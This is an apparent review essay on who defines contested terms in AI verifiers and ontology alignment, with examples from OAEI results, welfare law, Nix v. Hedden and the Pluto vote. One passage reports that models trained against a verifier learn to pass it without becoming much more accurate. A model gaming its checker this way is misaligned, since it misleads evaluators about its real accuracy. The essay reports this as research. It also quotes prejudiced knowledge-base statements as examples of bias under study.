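| LogMap | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| StringsAuto | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

All 15 scores rose under the discrete method, mainly because the matchers had missed many of the correspondences that the experts rejected. The same five matchers stayed at the top. StringsAuto, which compares only the spelling of names, fell from the middle to second from last. Cheatham and Hitzler had built StringsAuto, so they had nothing to gain from its fall. They suggest that the original reference may have favoured terms with similar names.

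The continuous method changed the order much more. YAM++ went from first to last and LogMap from the top three to the bottom three, because both give many correspondences a confidence of only 0.5 to 0.75 even when the names are identical. It isn't clear that this makes them worse matchers. Nobody had told developers that confidence should forecast how thirteen people would vote, and a developer may have intended 0.6 as a measure of similarity.

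As with the ratings for "swat", a vote share of 0.54 doesn't show whether people disagreed about a word, a fact or how strict to be. Still, a verifier's designer would rather know that seven of thirteen people supported a postulate than see it listed with a confidence of 1.0.

### A crowd for $134.40

Thirteen experts are hard to recruit, so Cheatham and Hitzler put the same 168 questions to 40 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They didn't require any qualifications and paid 16 cents for every eight questions. The survey cost $134.40 and took less than two days.

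The crowd largely agreed with the experts. Its answers on the 168 correspondences scored 0.91 against the experts' under the continuous method. Replacing the experts' votes with the crowd's changed no matcher's continuous score by more than 0.02. The crowd was also divided over much the same correspondences, which is good evidence that the disagreement wasn't peculiar to the thirteen experts.

Cheatham and Hitzler also tried to identify the best workers by selecting the ten who had agreed with the experts on at least eight of the nine unanimous questions. On the difficult correspondences, these ten did slightly worse than the whole crowd and about as well as ten workers chosen at random. Recognizing an obvious match, such as "hasSurname" and "hasLastName", apparently doesn't make someone better at judging a difficult one, such as whether an attendee is a delegate.

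The result may not carry over to specialist fields. Most people with a degree have some idea of what happens at a conference, but Stanford researchers who used the same marketplace to check biomedical ontologies had to test their workers first. The crowd may be less competent in biomedicine, but Cheatham and Hitzler think its precise vocabulary leaves less room for interpretation, so the right answers may be clearer.

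### The 2025 campaign

*Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes the several reference alignments that OAEI now has for the Conference track. The oldest is ra1. An extended version, ra2, is free of coherence violations. The main one is now rar2, a corrected version of ra2 that the organizers chose because it is also free of conservativity violations. They keep it secret so that developers can't tune their matchers to it.

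All the correspondences in rar2 have a confidence of 1.0. The organizers also report scores on an "uncertain" version that follows Cheatham and Hitzler's method, but they built it from ra1, not rar2. OAEI therefore has one reference that avoids unwanted consequences and another that records disagreement, but none that does both.

Scoring against a repaired reference also makes the choice of repair part of the right answer. If the organizers had repaired the alignment between the two societies by dropping "participant", a matcher that kept it and dropped "speaker" would lose points twice, although its alignment is just as conservative. For a new track on defence and security ontologies, OAEI (2026) uses the repaired references for the main scores but also publishes the unrepaired ones, so anyone can see what the repair removed.

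Seven matchers entered the Conference track in 2025. The table gives their F-measures on four versions of the reference, and the number of conservativity violations in their alignments.

| | Main (rar2) | Old (ra1) | Discrete | Continuous | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 90 |
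| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 101 |
| MDMapper | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 |

LSMatch is a useful baseline because it finds no more of the correspondences in the main reference than a program that only looks for identical names. ALIN beats LSMatch by 0.11 on ra1, but by only 0.04 once the organizers remove the correspondences that most people rejected, and the two score the same on the continuous method. Much of the apparent progress beyond comparing names therefore came from reproducing decisions that most people didn't share.

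The best score on the main reference is also no higher than 0.65, and Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that matchers for this kind of task have reached a plateau. Disagreement among people probably explains some of this, because a matcher can't determine from the ontologies alone how three evaluators voted on a close case.

In another of OAEI's tests, matchers can query a simulated user whose answers come from the reference alignment. On the Conference ontologies, this raised ALIN's F-measure from 0.67 to 0.79. When the organizers made 10% of the user's answers wrong, ALIN scored 0.71, and at 20% it scored 0.64, which is worse than without any queries. LogMap makes fewer queries and was less affected. In this test, a real user who rejected a match between "Attendee" and "Delegate" for good reasons would be counted as wrong.

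### Matchers built on language models

Language models had mixed results in ontology matching in 2025, even though they contain far more information about how people use words than programs that compare spellings do. *Agent-OM* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2023) describes a matcher built from two language-model agents, one that retrieves information about the terms and one that matches them. The matcher came fourth of seven on the Conference track's main reference and last on the continuous method.

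It did better in the Anatomy track, which matches terms for human and mouse anatomy, coming second of 11 with an F-measure of 0.92. It also had the best average on archaeological vocabularies in different languages, where comparing spellings helps little, though that average was only 0.33. It was the only matcher to find any correct correspondences between French and Italian. On a test of cancer terms, it scored 0.21, while the best matcher scored 0.78.

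Agent-OM's alignments also had 136 coherence violations, the most of any matcher on the Conference track. Eight of its 21 alignments left at least one term that could no longer apply to anything. One would expect this from a program that judges each pair of terms separately. "Speaker" matches "speaker" and "participant" matches "participant", and the problem appears only when both matches are combined with the computing society's axiom.

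The best matcher on the cancer terms, LogMapLLM, uses a language model more sparingly, only for uncertain correspondences. It is a version of LogMap, an older matcher that repairs its own alignments. Without any training examples, it beat LogMap on all five biomedical tests. On Anatomy, its precision was 0.96 against LogMap's 0.92, its recall was almost the same, and its alignment was coherent. Newer language models would probably raise both matchers' scores, but a better model of how people use words won't make an alignment coherent unless something also checks the correspondences together.

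### Is the matcher wrong, or the reference?

A language model often proposes a sensible correspondence that isn't in the reference. In *OAEI-LLM*, Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2024) created a dataset that sorts mismatches with the reference by type. The model may have matched a term to something irrelevant, or to a broader or narrower term than the intended one. The rest are "disputed mappings", where the model chose a relevant term that differs from the one in the reference. The researchers call these disputed because they can't guarantee that the reference is right.

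Qiang and colleagues give the example of the term "Chair", which the reference alignment equates with "Chairman" in the other ontology. The language model Llama 3 8B chose "ConferenceChair" instead. They introduce this pairing as a typical hallucination, but their dataset lists it as a disputed mapping. Either description is defensible. If "Chair" also covers people who chair a single session, "ConferenceChair" is too narrow. Otherwise, it may be the better match.

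They used another language model to assign the labels, and acknowledge that the result may depend on which model they chose. A model from the same company could easily share the first model's understanding of "chair" and so mistake an error for a dispute. They suggest that a vote among several models or a panel of human experts would be more reliable.

Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Crowd-OM*, propose sending disputed correspondences to a crowd. They write that counting these correspondences as errors has skewed matchers' scores, and that they typically have no lasting right answer. In their example, "NCI" usually means the National Cancer Institute, but Australian researchers are more likely to mean the National Computational Infrastructure. Their system therefore lets people change their answers and puts a date on each result.

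The system accepts a correspondence if more than half of the annotators do, though a field that needs more certainty can raise the threshold. To stop non-experts from outvoting experts, it mixes in test questions and gives each annotator u a trust score τ(u), the share of test questions she got right. The score for a correspondence q is

w(q) = (1/N) Σ d(u, q) × τ(u),

where N is the number of annotators and d(u, q) is 1 if annotator u considers the terms equivalent and 0 if not.

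This formula counts a "no" as zero whoever gives it, so the trust scores reduce only the "yes" votes. Suppose ten annotators each have a trust score of 0.7 and seven of them vote yes. The score is 0.49, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject a correspondence that 70% of equally trusted annotators accept. Dividing by the sum of the trust scores instead of by N would fix this.

The choice of test questions is harder to fix. Questions with the expected answer "yes" come from correspondences that the matcher and the reference share, so annotators gain trust by agreeing with both. Some questions with the expected answer "no" are disputed correspondences that fail the coherence check. But two correspondences can fail the check together when only one of them is wrong. If the medical society had declared that no speaker is a participant, an annotator who correctly equated the two societies' speakers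 could lose trust because a matcher had also equated their participants.

Qiang and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated annotators and found that the trust scores helped when experts were in the minority, as they usually are in a crowd. They assumed that the reference was right about every disputed correspondence. The test therefore shows that the system can recover the reference from mostly unreliable annotators, but not whether it can detect errors in the reference.

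## When does a disputed definition change the verdict?

A dispute about a definition doesn't affect a verifier's verdict if the reasoning doesn't depend on that definition. Suppose a benefit goes to children who live with a parent. Dana lives with her stepfather, Victor, and a language model concludes that she qualifies. Whether a verifier accepts this conclusion depends on whether it takes for granted that a stepfather is a parent, and on who else lives with Dana.

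### One child and three backgrounds

In logic, the rule and the two facts about Dana are

∀x (Qualifies(x) ↔ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)))

LivesWith(dana, victor)

Stepfather(victor, dana)

where x is any child. Nothing here connects "stepfather" with "parent", so the connection has to come from the background B.

If B contains "Stepparents are parents", the solver can prove that Dana qualifies, so the step is valid. If B contains "Stepparents are not parents" and the premises add that Dana lives with no other parent, the solver can prove that she doesn't qualify, so the verifier reports a contradiction. If B contains neither statement, Victor may or may not be her parent, so the step is ungrounded.

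The contradiction also depends on the "if and only if" in the rule. If the translating model had written only "if", living without a parent wouldn't exclude Dana, and the step would be ungrounded instead.

If the background doesn't specify whether a stepparent is a parent, VeriCoT's language model may add a premise that does. "A stepparent is a parent" is an obvious one for it to add, and unless the optional judge rejects it, the program will settle the dispute in Dana's favour without anyone having considered the question.

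| Background | Dana lives only with Victor | She also lives with her mother | Nobody has said who else lives there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepparents are parents | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Stepparents are not parents | Contradicted | Valid | Ungrounded |
| Neither statement | Ungrounded | Valid | Ungrounded |

The dispute makes no difference if Dana also lives with her mother, because "A mother is a parent" gives the solver another proof. Rejecting a background statement s changes a "valid" verdict only if every available proof uses s, meaning that P and B entail C, but P and B without s do not. If some proof doesn't use s, that proof still holds in classical logic even if the denial of s is added. The same condition applies to a "contradicted" verdict, except that the proofs show the conclusion is false.

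A designer has to apply this test to the disputed claim in all its forms. If B also contains "A stepfather is a father" and "A father is a parent", deleting "Stepparents are parents" does not change the verdict, because the other two sentences still imply that a stepfather is a parent. Someone who disputes the deleted sentence would not accept that inference either.

The condition can also fail outside classical logic. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) builds knowledge bases in a logic where an added premise can defeat a conclusion. Suppose the benefit goes to children who live with a parent unless their parents earn too much. A verifier using such a logic might conclude that Dana qualifies because the mother lives with Dana and earns less than the limit. It would have to withdraw that conclusion if it learned that stepparents count as parents and that Victor is rich.

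### Real disputes about who is a parent

Counting Victor as a parent helps Dana get this benefit, but the same definition can cost other children money. Supplemental Security Income, a US programme, treats part of a parent's income as the child's own, which typically reduces payments to disabled or blind children (Social Security Administration, 2023).

The Social Security Administration used to count a stepparent's income even if the child's own parent had permanently left the household. A federal appeals court ruled against this, and in February 1999 the agency began to apply the ruling, but only in the states under that court, such as Connecticut. Two children in identical households could then receive different payments because they lived in different states. The agency's *Parent-to-Child Deeming From Stepparents* (2008) extended the court's approach to the whole country.

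Under the current rule in the Social Security Administration's *Deeming of Income*, a stepparent's income matters if the child lives with both the parent and the stepparent. Neither "Stepparents are parents" nor "Stepparents are not parents" expresses this condition. A verifier would also need to know which period the case concerns, because the agency's manual defines "parent" differently for periods before and after 16 June 2008.

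In *King v. Smith* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a much broader definition of a parent. A federal programme gave aid to needy children who had lost a parent's support, for example because the parent was continually absent. Alabama counted any able-bodied man who "cohabited" with the mother as a "substitute father", and therefore as a parent who wasn't absent, even if he didn't live with the children or give them anything. Mrs. Sylvester Smith's four children lost their aid because a Mr. Williams visited her at weekends. He had nine children of his own and didn't support hers.

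Between June 1964, when the rule took effect, and January 1967, the number of children receiving this aid in Alabama fell by about 16,000, or 22%. Some may have lost it for reasons other than the rule. The Court held that "parent" in the federal law meant someone with a legal duty to support the child. In Alabama, a stepfather had that duty only if he had legal custody or had voluntarily taken on the role of a parent. On this definition, Dana's case would depend on facts about Victor that the premises don't include.

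Public sources a designer might consult also disagree. The *en stepparent* page of ConceptNet, a large collection of commonsense statements, lists a stepparent as a type of parent and, oddly, as a type of stepfamily. The law firm Unified Lawyers explains that Australia's Family Law Act defines a stepparent as someone who is not a parent of the child. A verifier would approve Dana's claim if it relied on ConceptNet and reject it if it relied on the Australian definition.

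The *father (P22)* page of CityGraph, a university knowledge graph, tells editors to record a stepfather under "stepparent" instead of "father". A program searching the graph for Dana's father would find nobody. A solver would treat that as missing information, but many database programs treat whatever they can't find as false.

### When a model's error is about a word

Disputes about definitions can look like factual errors. For example, two people may both know Sarah's height but disagree about whether it counts as "tall". This is called a metalinguistic disagreement. Allen and Groth (2024), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, tried to estimate how often such disagreements look like factual errors when language models check facts.

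Allen and Groth took 250 statements from Wikidata, a public database, and paired each with the summary of a related Wikipedia article. Nine language models from 2024 or earlier read the summaries, judged whether the statements were true, and gave their reasons. Every rejection counted as an error. GPT-4o then read the model's reasons and judged whether the disagreement was really about the meaning of a term.

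On average, the models rejected 24.6% of the statements. GPT-4o judged that 9.7% of all the statements (range 4.0% to 26.4%) involved a disagreement about terms, which is about 39% of the apparent errors.

| Model | Apparent errors (of 250) | Judged to be about a term | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 11 | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 28 | 39% |
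| Mistral 7B | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Average of all nine | 62 | 24 | 40% |

Wikidata records that James II of England was "followed by" Mary II. Claude 3 Haiku rejected this on the grounds that Mary "replaced" James after he was deposed and so did not directly succeed him. It also rejected the statement that chocolate is "made from" sugar, on the grounds that sugar is an addition and not a primary ingredient.

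The chocolate example is fairly convincing, since people do sometimes use "made from" for the main ingredient only. The James II example looks more like a mistake, because a monarch who replaces another normally follows him. It would also rarely affect a verifier. The Wikipedia summary states that Mary replaced James, so the step to "Mary reigned after James" can be proved without the disputed phrase.

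Mistral 7B's figures are another reason for caution. This small model rejected half of the statements, and its explanations probably didn't contain 66 defensible interpretations of terms. When a model makes a mistake and then has to explain it, the explanation can easily read like a dispute over a definition.

Allen and Groth acknowledge that the disagreements may be artifacts of using a model as the judge, or may really be hallucinations or misreadings, and that 250 statements is a small sample. They planned to ask people whether their disagreement with each statement was about the facts or about a term. No results from such a study seem to have appeared. Allen's *Elenchus* uses human judgment for a different purpose. A language model suggests that some of an expert's claims conflict, and the expert decides whether they do.

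A current model might be a better judge. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and language models decided whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 uses from Reddit. The best model was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the 73 people. But when people disagreed, their reasons revealed inconsistencies in the study's categories that a count of correct answers would not show.

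*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging. Models turned database entries into sentences, and one of the researchers checked 110 outputs from each of two models. Twelve of the 220 outputs added something that the database didn't support, and the two language models acting as judges flagged only one of them. On the full dataset, the judges caught some changes of meaning, such as "official language" where the database had only "language". Allen and Groth's 9.7% could therefore be too high or too low.

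### Contested statements in shared resources

A verifier that uses a shared collection of common-sense statements may take on its contributors' prejudices. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, looked for such prejudices in ConceptNet, which comes largely from volunteers, and GenericsKB, a collection of general sentences from websites. They searched both for statements that used one of 329 words for groups of people, such as nationalities, religions and professions, and used two automatic classifiers to find those that were positive or negative about the group.

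The two classifiers flagged 4.5% and 3.4% of more than 100,000 statements in ConceptNet, and 36.5% and 38.6% of about 30,000 in GenericsKB. ConceptNet links "lawyer" to "dishonest", and one sentence in GenericsKB calls lawyers a "registered menace to society". A verifier that treated the ConceptNet link as a general rule would accept the step from "Ms Cole is a lawyer" to "Ms Cole is dishonest".

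These percentages come from classifiers that detect tone rather than whether a statement is contested, so they could include a harmless sentence such as "Firefighters save lives". When Mehrabi and colleagues compared the classifiers' results with human labels, people agreed with only a third to a little over half of the flags for prejudice. The classifiers also missed some prejudice. Still, the examples show that both collections include statements that not everybody accepts.

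*Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models* (2024) tests for a related problem in programs that add missing facts to a database. The programs must match first names with 50 occupations dominated by men or by women, although a name alone can't show what someone does. According to the paper, stereotypes might make such guesses more accurate on average, but could be a severe problem in law. A verifier's designer should care about this even if the guesses are usually right, because a step that depends on someone's first name is not valid.

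*Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) argues for identifying stereotypes explicitly, since they are otherwise mixed in with the objective facts in a collection. A verifier would have to use that label to keep stereotypes out of proofs. "Many people believe that lawyers are dishonest" is a useful fact about what people believe, but it doesn't entail anything about a particular lawyer such as Ms Cole.

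### How one background can spread

A background can affect more than the answers a verifier checks directly, because developers can also use it to filter statements and to train and score models.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a filter of this kind in *Vera*. Vera is a language model that scores how plausible a commonsense statement is. They trained it on about seven million statements from 19 question-answering datasets and two collections of common sense, one of them GenericsKB. In one test, GPT-3 wrote background statements to help another model answer questions. That model's accuracy was 60.5% without the statements, 67.4% with them, and 70.7% when Vera first removed the ones it scored as implausible.

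So a filter built from shared resources can change what another model relies on, and in this test it helped. Liu and colleagues warn that Vera's training data may contain bias, but they didn't test whether the filter favours prejudiced statements. This is plausible because they treated each sentence from the collections as true and made false ones by replacing its subject with random alternatives. If "Lawyers are dishonest" was in the collections, Vera learned to accept it and perhaps to reject "Nurses are dishonest".

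The evidence on training is more direct. Mehrabi and colleagues examined COMeT, a language model that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet to produce new commonsense statements. One of its outputs was that Muslims cause terrorism. When Mehrabi and colleagues retrained COMeT without the statements their classifiers had flagged, the share of outputs that people rated neutral rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, but the share rated valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%.

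Removing the flagged statements reduced the problem only a little, because the classifiers had missed some prejudiced statements and COMeT had also learned from a large amount of ordinary text before it was trained on ConceptNet.

Definitions can have a similar effect, at least on a small scale. In *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, Amouhadi (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 110 examples in which an invented object was both a square and a circle. The model then described the object as only one of these in 30.8% of trials, up from 3.6%. This is weak evidence about verifiers because the study tested one small model on an impossible object.

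VeriCoT's training results show that a model can learn to pass a verifier more often without becoming much more accurate. A model trained this way might also learn the verifier's definition of "parent" and apply it at a school or benefits office that uses a different one. This seems likely if the training includes many cases like Dana's, but none of these studies tested it.

When the background serves as an answer key, a model can lose marks for using a word differently. We can roughly estimate the effect from Allen and Groth's results. If the models were right in every disagreement about a term, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 89.6% to 93.6% and Mistral 7B's from 49.6% to 76.0%. Of the nine models, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were one error apart, would swap places in the ranking. In ontology matching, where experts also disagreed about many of the reference answers,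 accounting for the disagreement changed the ranking much more.

The three uses could also reinforce one another. If developers used the same background truths for filtering, training and scoring, a model could adopt a doubtful definition without any of their tests revealing it. This worry is reasonable, but it is inferred from separate studies, none of which followed one disputed definition through all three uses.

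### Reasons to expect few harmful cases

Most steps depend on arithmetic, dates, names and ordinary words in their clearest uses, not on words like "parent" in a case like Dana's. Even "parent" is clear for the many children who live with a biological or adoptive parent. When a chain does use a disputed statement, its conclusion may have another proof that avoids it.

Without a verifier, the check often falls to a person whose background assumptions nobody can inspect. In *King v. Smith*, Alabama officials testified about how often a couple had to have sexual relations to count as cohabiting. One said at least once a week, another said once every three months, and a third said once every six months. A family's aid could therefore depend on which official handled its case. A designer who turned the rule into logic would have had to choose one figure, which a lawyer could then have challenged.

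This argument strongly supports verifiers with a written background. It gives much weaker support to Vera, whose background is spread across billions of parameters, or to a verifier that asks a language model whether each premise is "acceptable".

One can also correct definitions as disputes arise, as the courts did for "parent". But Alabama's rule was in force for four years before the Supreme Court struck it down, and more than nine years passed between the Social Security Administration's partial correction and the national one. Both corrections also required someone to bring a case, and a rejected applicant who sees only the word "contradicted" may not know there is a definition to challenge.

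If a verifier's operators stored the formulas for each case, they could correct a disputed definition and rerun every past verdict in a day, which no welfare office could do with paper files. This works only while the definition remains a separate statement. Once developers have trained a model on the verdicts, deleting the definition from the background doesn't remove its influence on the model.

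Nobody has measured how common harmful cases are. They are probably a small share of all verdicts but a much larger share in fields such as welfare and family law, where many people's circumstances don't fit the standard examples.

### How to measure them

The share of verdicts that do harm in this way can be written as

h = d × n × u,

where d is the share of verdicts whose proof uses a disputed statement, n is the share of those with no other proof, and u is the share of *those* that someone acts on before anyone corrects them. If d were 10%, n 30% and u 20%, h would be 0.6%, or 6,000 people in a service that gave a million verdicts a year. These numbers are invented. Allen and Groth's 9.7% can't be used for d, because it describes single statements that models rejected, not proofs that a verifier accepted.

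The quantity n is the easiest to measure, because a program can run the solver with the disputed statement, without it, and with its negation, and count how often the verdict changes. Estimating u would require following real decisions to see who acted on them and whether anyone appealed.

To estimate d, people have to judge whether a statement is disputed and whether the dispute is about a word or a fact. Researchers could start by comparing sources. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a database that keeps incompatible claims apart and finds disagreements by checking which sets of claims can't be true together. This would detect the conflict between ConceptNet and the Family Law Act, but it wouldn't detect a dispute over a definition that every source shares, even if some of the people it affects would reject it.

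Language models can help choose which statements people should look at first. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The models' majority answer was less accurate when the models disagreed more. The researchers had first asked models to imitate particular experts, but this produced little variation.

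People would also have to check a random sample of statements on which the models agree. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies share errors, which the study would otherwise miss. The sample should come from real applications and include many households like Dana's, since logic puzzles rarely depend on what counts as a parent.

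## Who should decide what a contested word means?

Someone has to choose the verifier's definition of "parent", because measuring how often a definition changes verdicts doesn't show which one it should use. That could be the verifier's builder, the organization that deploys it, experts, ordinary speakers, a court or legislature, or the people whom the verdicts affect. Carnap would let any of them choose definitions for their own formal language, but a claimant who has just lost a benefit will want to know why that choice applies to her.

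The verifier's builder has to write down some definition, and for many technical details nobody else cares enough to choose one. Mathlib's developers defined 1/0 as 0, and mathematicians accept this because the convention is public and they know to look for it. But a builder usually knows little about the places where people will use the verifier. AWS's suggested 40-hour threshold for "full-time" suits some employers and misclassifies most of the staff at others.

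The organization that deploys the verifier knows more, and when the disputed word comes from its own rules, it also wrote them. Only Ryanair, for example, can decide when Ryanair offers refunds. But the organization often benefits from one of the answers. In 1886, the official who collected customs duties at the port of New York also had to decide what counted as a vegetable, and an importer sued him over it.

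### Tomatoes at the customs house

John Nix had imported tomatoes from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10% duty on vegetables but none on fruit. Edward Hedden, the collector, charged the duty. Nix paid under protest and sued to get his money back.

The trial summary in FindLaw's copy of the judgment shows that there was little evidence, and that neither side called a botanist or a shopper. Nix's lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" and "vegetable" and asked two merchants, who had sold both for 30 years, whether the trade used the words differently. Both said no. One added that traders apply "fruit" only to plants or parts of plants that contain seeds. Because "only" makes seeds necessary but not sufficient for being a fruit, a solver couldn't derive from this testimony that tomatoes are fruit.

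In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court agreed that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, like cucumbers and peas. But the words "fruit" and "vegetable" had no special meaning in the trade, so the Court gave them their ordinary meaning. It ruled against Nix and classed tomatoes as vegetables because people usually eat them with the main part of dinner, not as dessert. The justices took "judicial notice" of the words' ordinary meaning, which means they relied on what they already knew and didn't require evidence. They treated dictionaries only as aids to memory.

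Ordinary usage is a fair standard for a tax because the people who pay it have to be able to understand the law. It is less clear that judges can identify ordinary usage by consulting themselves, since Marti and colleagues found that people are bad at guessing how many others agree with them. The justices were probably right about tomatoes, but nine people's sense of who counts as a parent in a stepfamily would be a much less reliable guide to ordinary usage.

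Judges have started to consider language models as another source. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeals case that cites *Nix*, raised the question of whether "landscaping" covers installing a trampoline in the ground, and Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately to suggest that courts might consult the models about ordinary meaning. The models were trained on a lot of ordinary English, but a verifier that used one to define the words in another model's reasoning would again have the problem of shared errors.

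Courts hear both sides, give reasons in public and can order the losing side to comply, but they have to wait for someone to bring a case. A legislature can act earlier by defining the word itself. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/113/EC* (2001), which regulates jam, counts tomatoes, carrots and sweet potatoes as fruit "for the purposes of this Directive". But legislators can't foresee every product or household.

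A tomato is a fruit in European jam law and a vegetable under the American tariff of 1883. These definitions don't conflict, because each applies only to its own set of rules. The Supreme Court asked only how to classify tomatoes "within the meaning of the tariff act", so its ruling didn't stop botanists from calling them fruit.

### Leaving it to the experts

Putnam thought speakers routinely leave part of a word's meaning to other people, which he called the division of linguistic labour. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* he admits he can't tell an elm from a beech. When he says "elm" he still means elms, because some people in his community can tell them apart and he would accept their correction. Similarly, many people own gold rings, but few could test whether the metal is gold.

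If Putnam is right, a verifier may use what chemists know about gold to check a text by someone who knows no chemistry, since the writer meant whatever chemists identify as gold. This is the best argument for giving experts authority over background truths. But it holds only if the experts agree and the writer is deferring to them, and a cook who calls a tomato a vegetable isn't deferring to botanists.

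Astronomers disagreed about what counts as a planet. In 2005 they discovered Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune with more mass than Pluto. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which is responsible for naming objects in space, had different conventions for planets and small bodies, so its officers thought they couldn't name Eris until they knew which it was. *Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy et al., 2021) argues that the IAU should just have changed the naming procedure. That seems right, and it would have avoided the twenty years of dispute that followed.

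A first working group failed to reach agreement. The IAU then appointed a committee of seven and asked it to balance the science against "the need for social acceptance" (Ekers and Gingerich, *IAU Planet Definition Committee*, 2006). The committee proposed that anything orbiting the Sun and massive enough for gravity to make it round was a planet, unless it was a satellite of one. *Inside the planet definition process* (The Space Review, 2006) describes how the IAU's leaders kept this draft secret until eight days before the vote because they feared a heated debate. Astronomers at the meeting in Prague still strongly criticized the draft, and they had a different definition ready by the last day.

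Under the definition that passed, a planet orbits the Sun, is nearly round because of its own gravity, and "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. The planetary scientist Alan Stern, one of Metzger's co-authors, prefers to count as a planet anything that is round because of its own gravity and too light for the nuclear fusion that powers stars.

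| Is it a planet? | Committee's draft | IAU definition | Stern's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earth's Moon | No | No | Yes |
| Total in the Solar System | 12 at first | 8 | Over 100 |

The IAU didn't count the votes on this definition, and accounts of the result differ widely. The IAU (2006) announced "a great majority", and The Space Review put it at about 90%. According to Metzger and colleagues, Owen Gingerich, who had chaired the committee and watched by livestream, remembered a margin of about six votes in 400. He may have been thinking of a vote later that day, when a proposed name for objects like Pluto failed by 183 to 186.

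Only 424 astronomers took part, out of 2,412 people at the assembly, according to *IAU Planet Definition* (2008). The IAU had almost 10,000 members. Metzger and colleagues add that planetary geologists were largely absent, partly because many don't belong to the IAU and partly because the secrecy gave them no reason to come. Within five days, more than 300 planetary scientists had signed a petition against the result, according to Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*.

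### Whom the planet vote bound

The IAU's definition of "planet" formally binds hardly anyone. Ron Ekers, then the IAU's president, had explained before the vote that no law could enforce the IAU's recommendations, and the press release described the definition as being for "IAU usage". UCLA's *What makes a planet?* credits the IAU with "legal and scientific authority" to define the word, which is hard to reconcile with what Ekers wrote.

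The lawyer Leslie Tennen checked whether anything in space law depended on the word "planet" in *Legal Implications of the IAU Resolutions on Planet Definition* (2006). The main treaties cover "celestial bodies" and never mention planets. Even the international policy on "planetary protection", which limits how far spacecraft may contaminate other worlds, depends on whether a place is of interest in the search for life. In the terms of the stepfather case, the definition was disputed, but no legal verdict depended on it.

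Metzger and colleagues complain that textbooks nevertheless adopted the definition and presented it as the result of scientific advances. In *Pluto*, a 2006 news article, the NASA astronomer David Morrison remarks that textbook writers wanted a definition and now had one, but that planetary scientists might not change how they talked. Pearson mentions 2018 research that found they hadn't. So the vote seems to have affected schoolchildren, for whom it wasn't intended, more than specialists.

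Copying the definition directly into a verifier would also cause problems. The IAU gave conditions for being a planet and listed the eight planets in a footnote. The planetary scientist Ravi Kumar Kopparapu, quoted in National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026), points out that not even Earth or Jupiter has cleared its orbit, since both have asteroids nearby. If the verifier's designer encoded "cleared" as "no other bodies remain", the solver could prove that Earth isn't a planet, which contradicts the footnote. Astronomers avoid this by reading "cleared" more loosely. The definition also requires a planet to orbit the Sun, which excludes the roughly 6,000 known worlds around other stars. The IAU adopted a separate working definition for those in 2018.

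Correcting the definition has been harder than adopting it. In 2023 and 2024, Jean-Luc Margot and two colleagues submitted a version with numerical criteria. UCLA's *IAU Response to Proposed Planet Definition Resolution* reproduces the reply from the IAU's planetary division, which wanted a large discussion and a consensus before any vote. The executive committee never received the proposal. The procedure is sensible, but the people running it were protecting a definition that hadn't gone through it. A process for changing a verifier's background truths would probably give the first version the same advantage.

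### A standard that its users need not believe

Standards bodies at least have regular procedures for this kind of work. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is a small vocabulary of general terms such as "object", "quality" and "process". Builders of other ontologies place their own terms under these, so that a hospital's database can be combined with a laboratory's. According to *Capabilities* (2024), BFO was built for biology and medicine, and about 600 open-source projects now use it.

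BFO's supporters are philosophical realists, who hold that an ontology should represent what exists and not just how people talk or think. *Ontology and Cognitive Outcomes* (2020) concludes from this that one can evaluate any assertion in an ontology by asking whether it is true.

Critics reject this as a rule for building ontologies. Merrill asked in a 2010 paper whether ontological realism was "methodology or misdirection", and he continued his criticism in *Ontology, Ontologies, and Science* (2019). Also in 2010, Michel Dumontier and Robert Hoehndorf objected to BFO's requirement that every class have real instances, because scientists need to exchange theories about particles before anyone knows whether the particles exist. *A Husserlian ontology of the science of physics* (2026) argues that BFO's claim to be a top-level ontology "needs careful scrutiny", although it finds that BFO comes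 close to classifying the common-sense world.

Despite all this, BFO became an international standard in 2021. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, prepared it through its subcommittee on data management, and national standards bodies handle comments. ISO/IEC (2021) describes BFO as a resource for exchanging information among different systems. One can accept it as a convention for that purpose without sharing its authors' view of how reality divides up.

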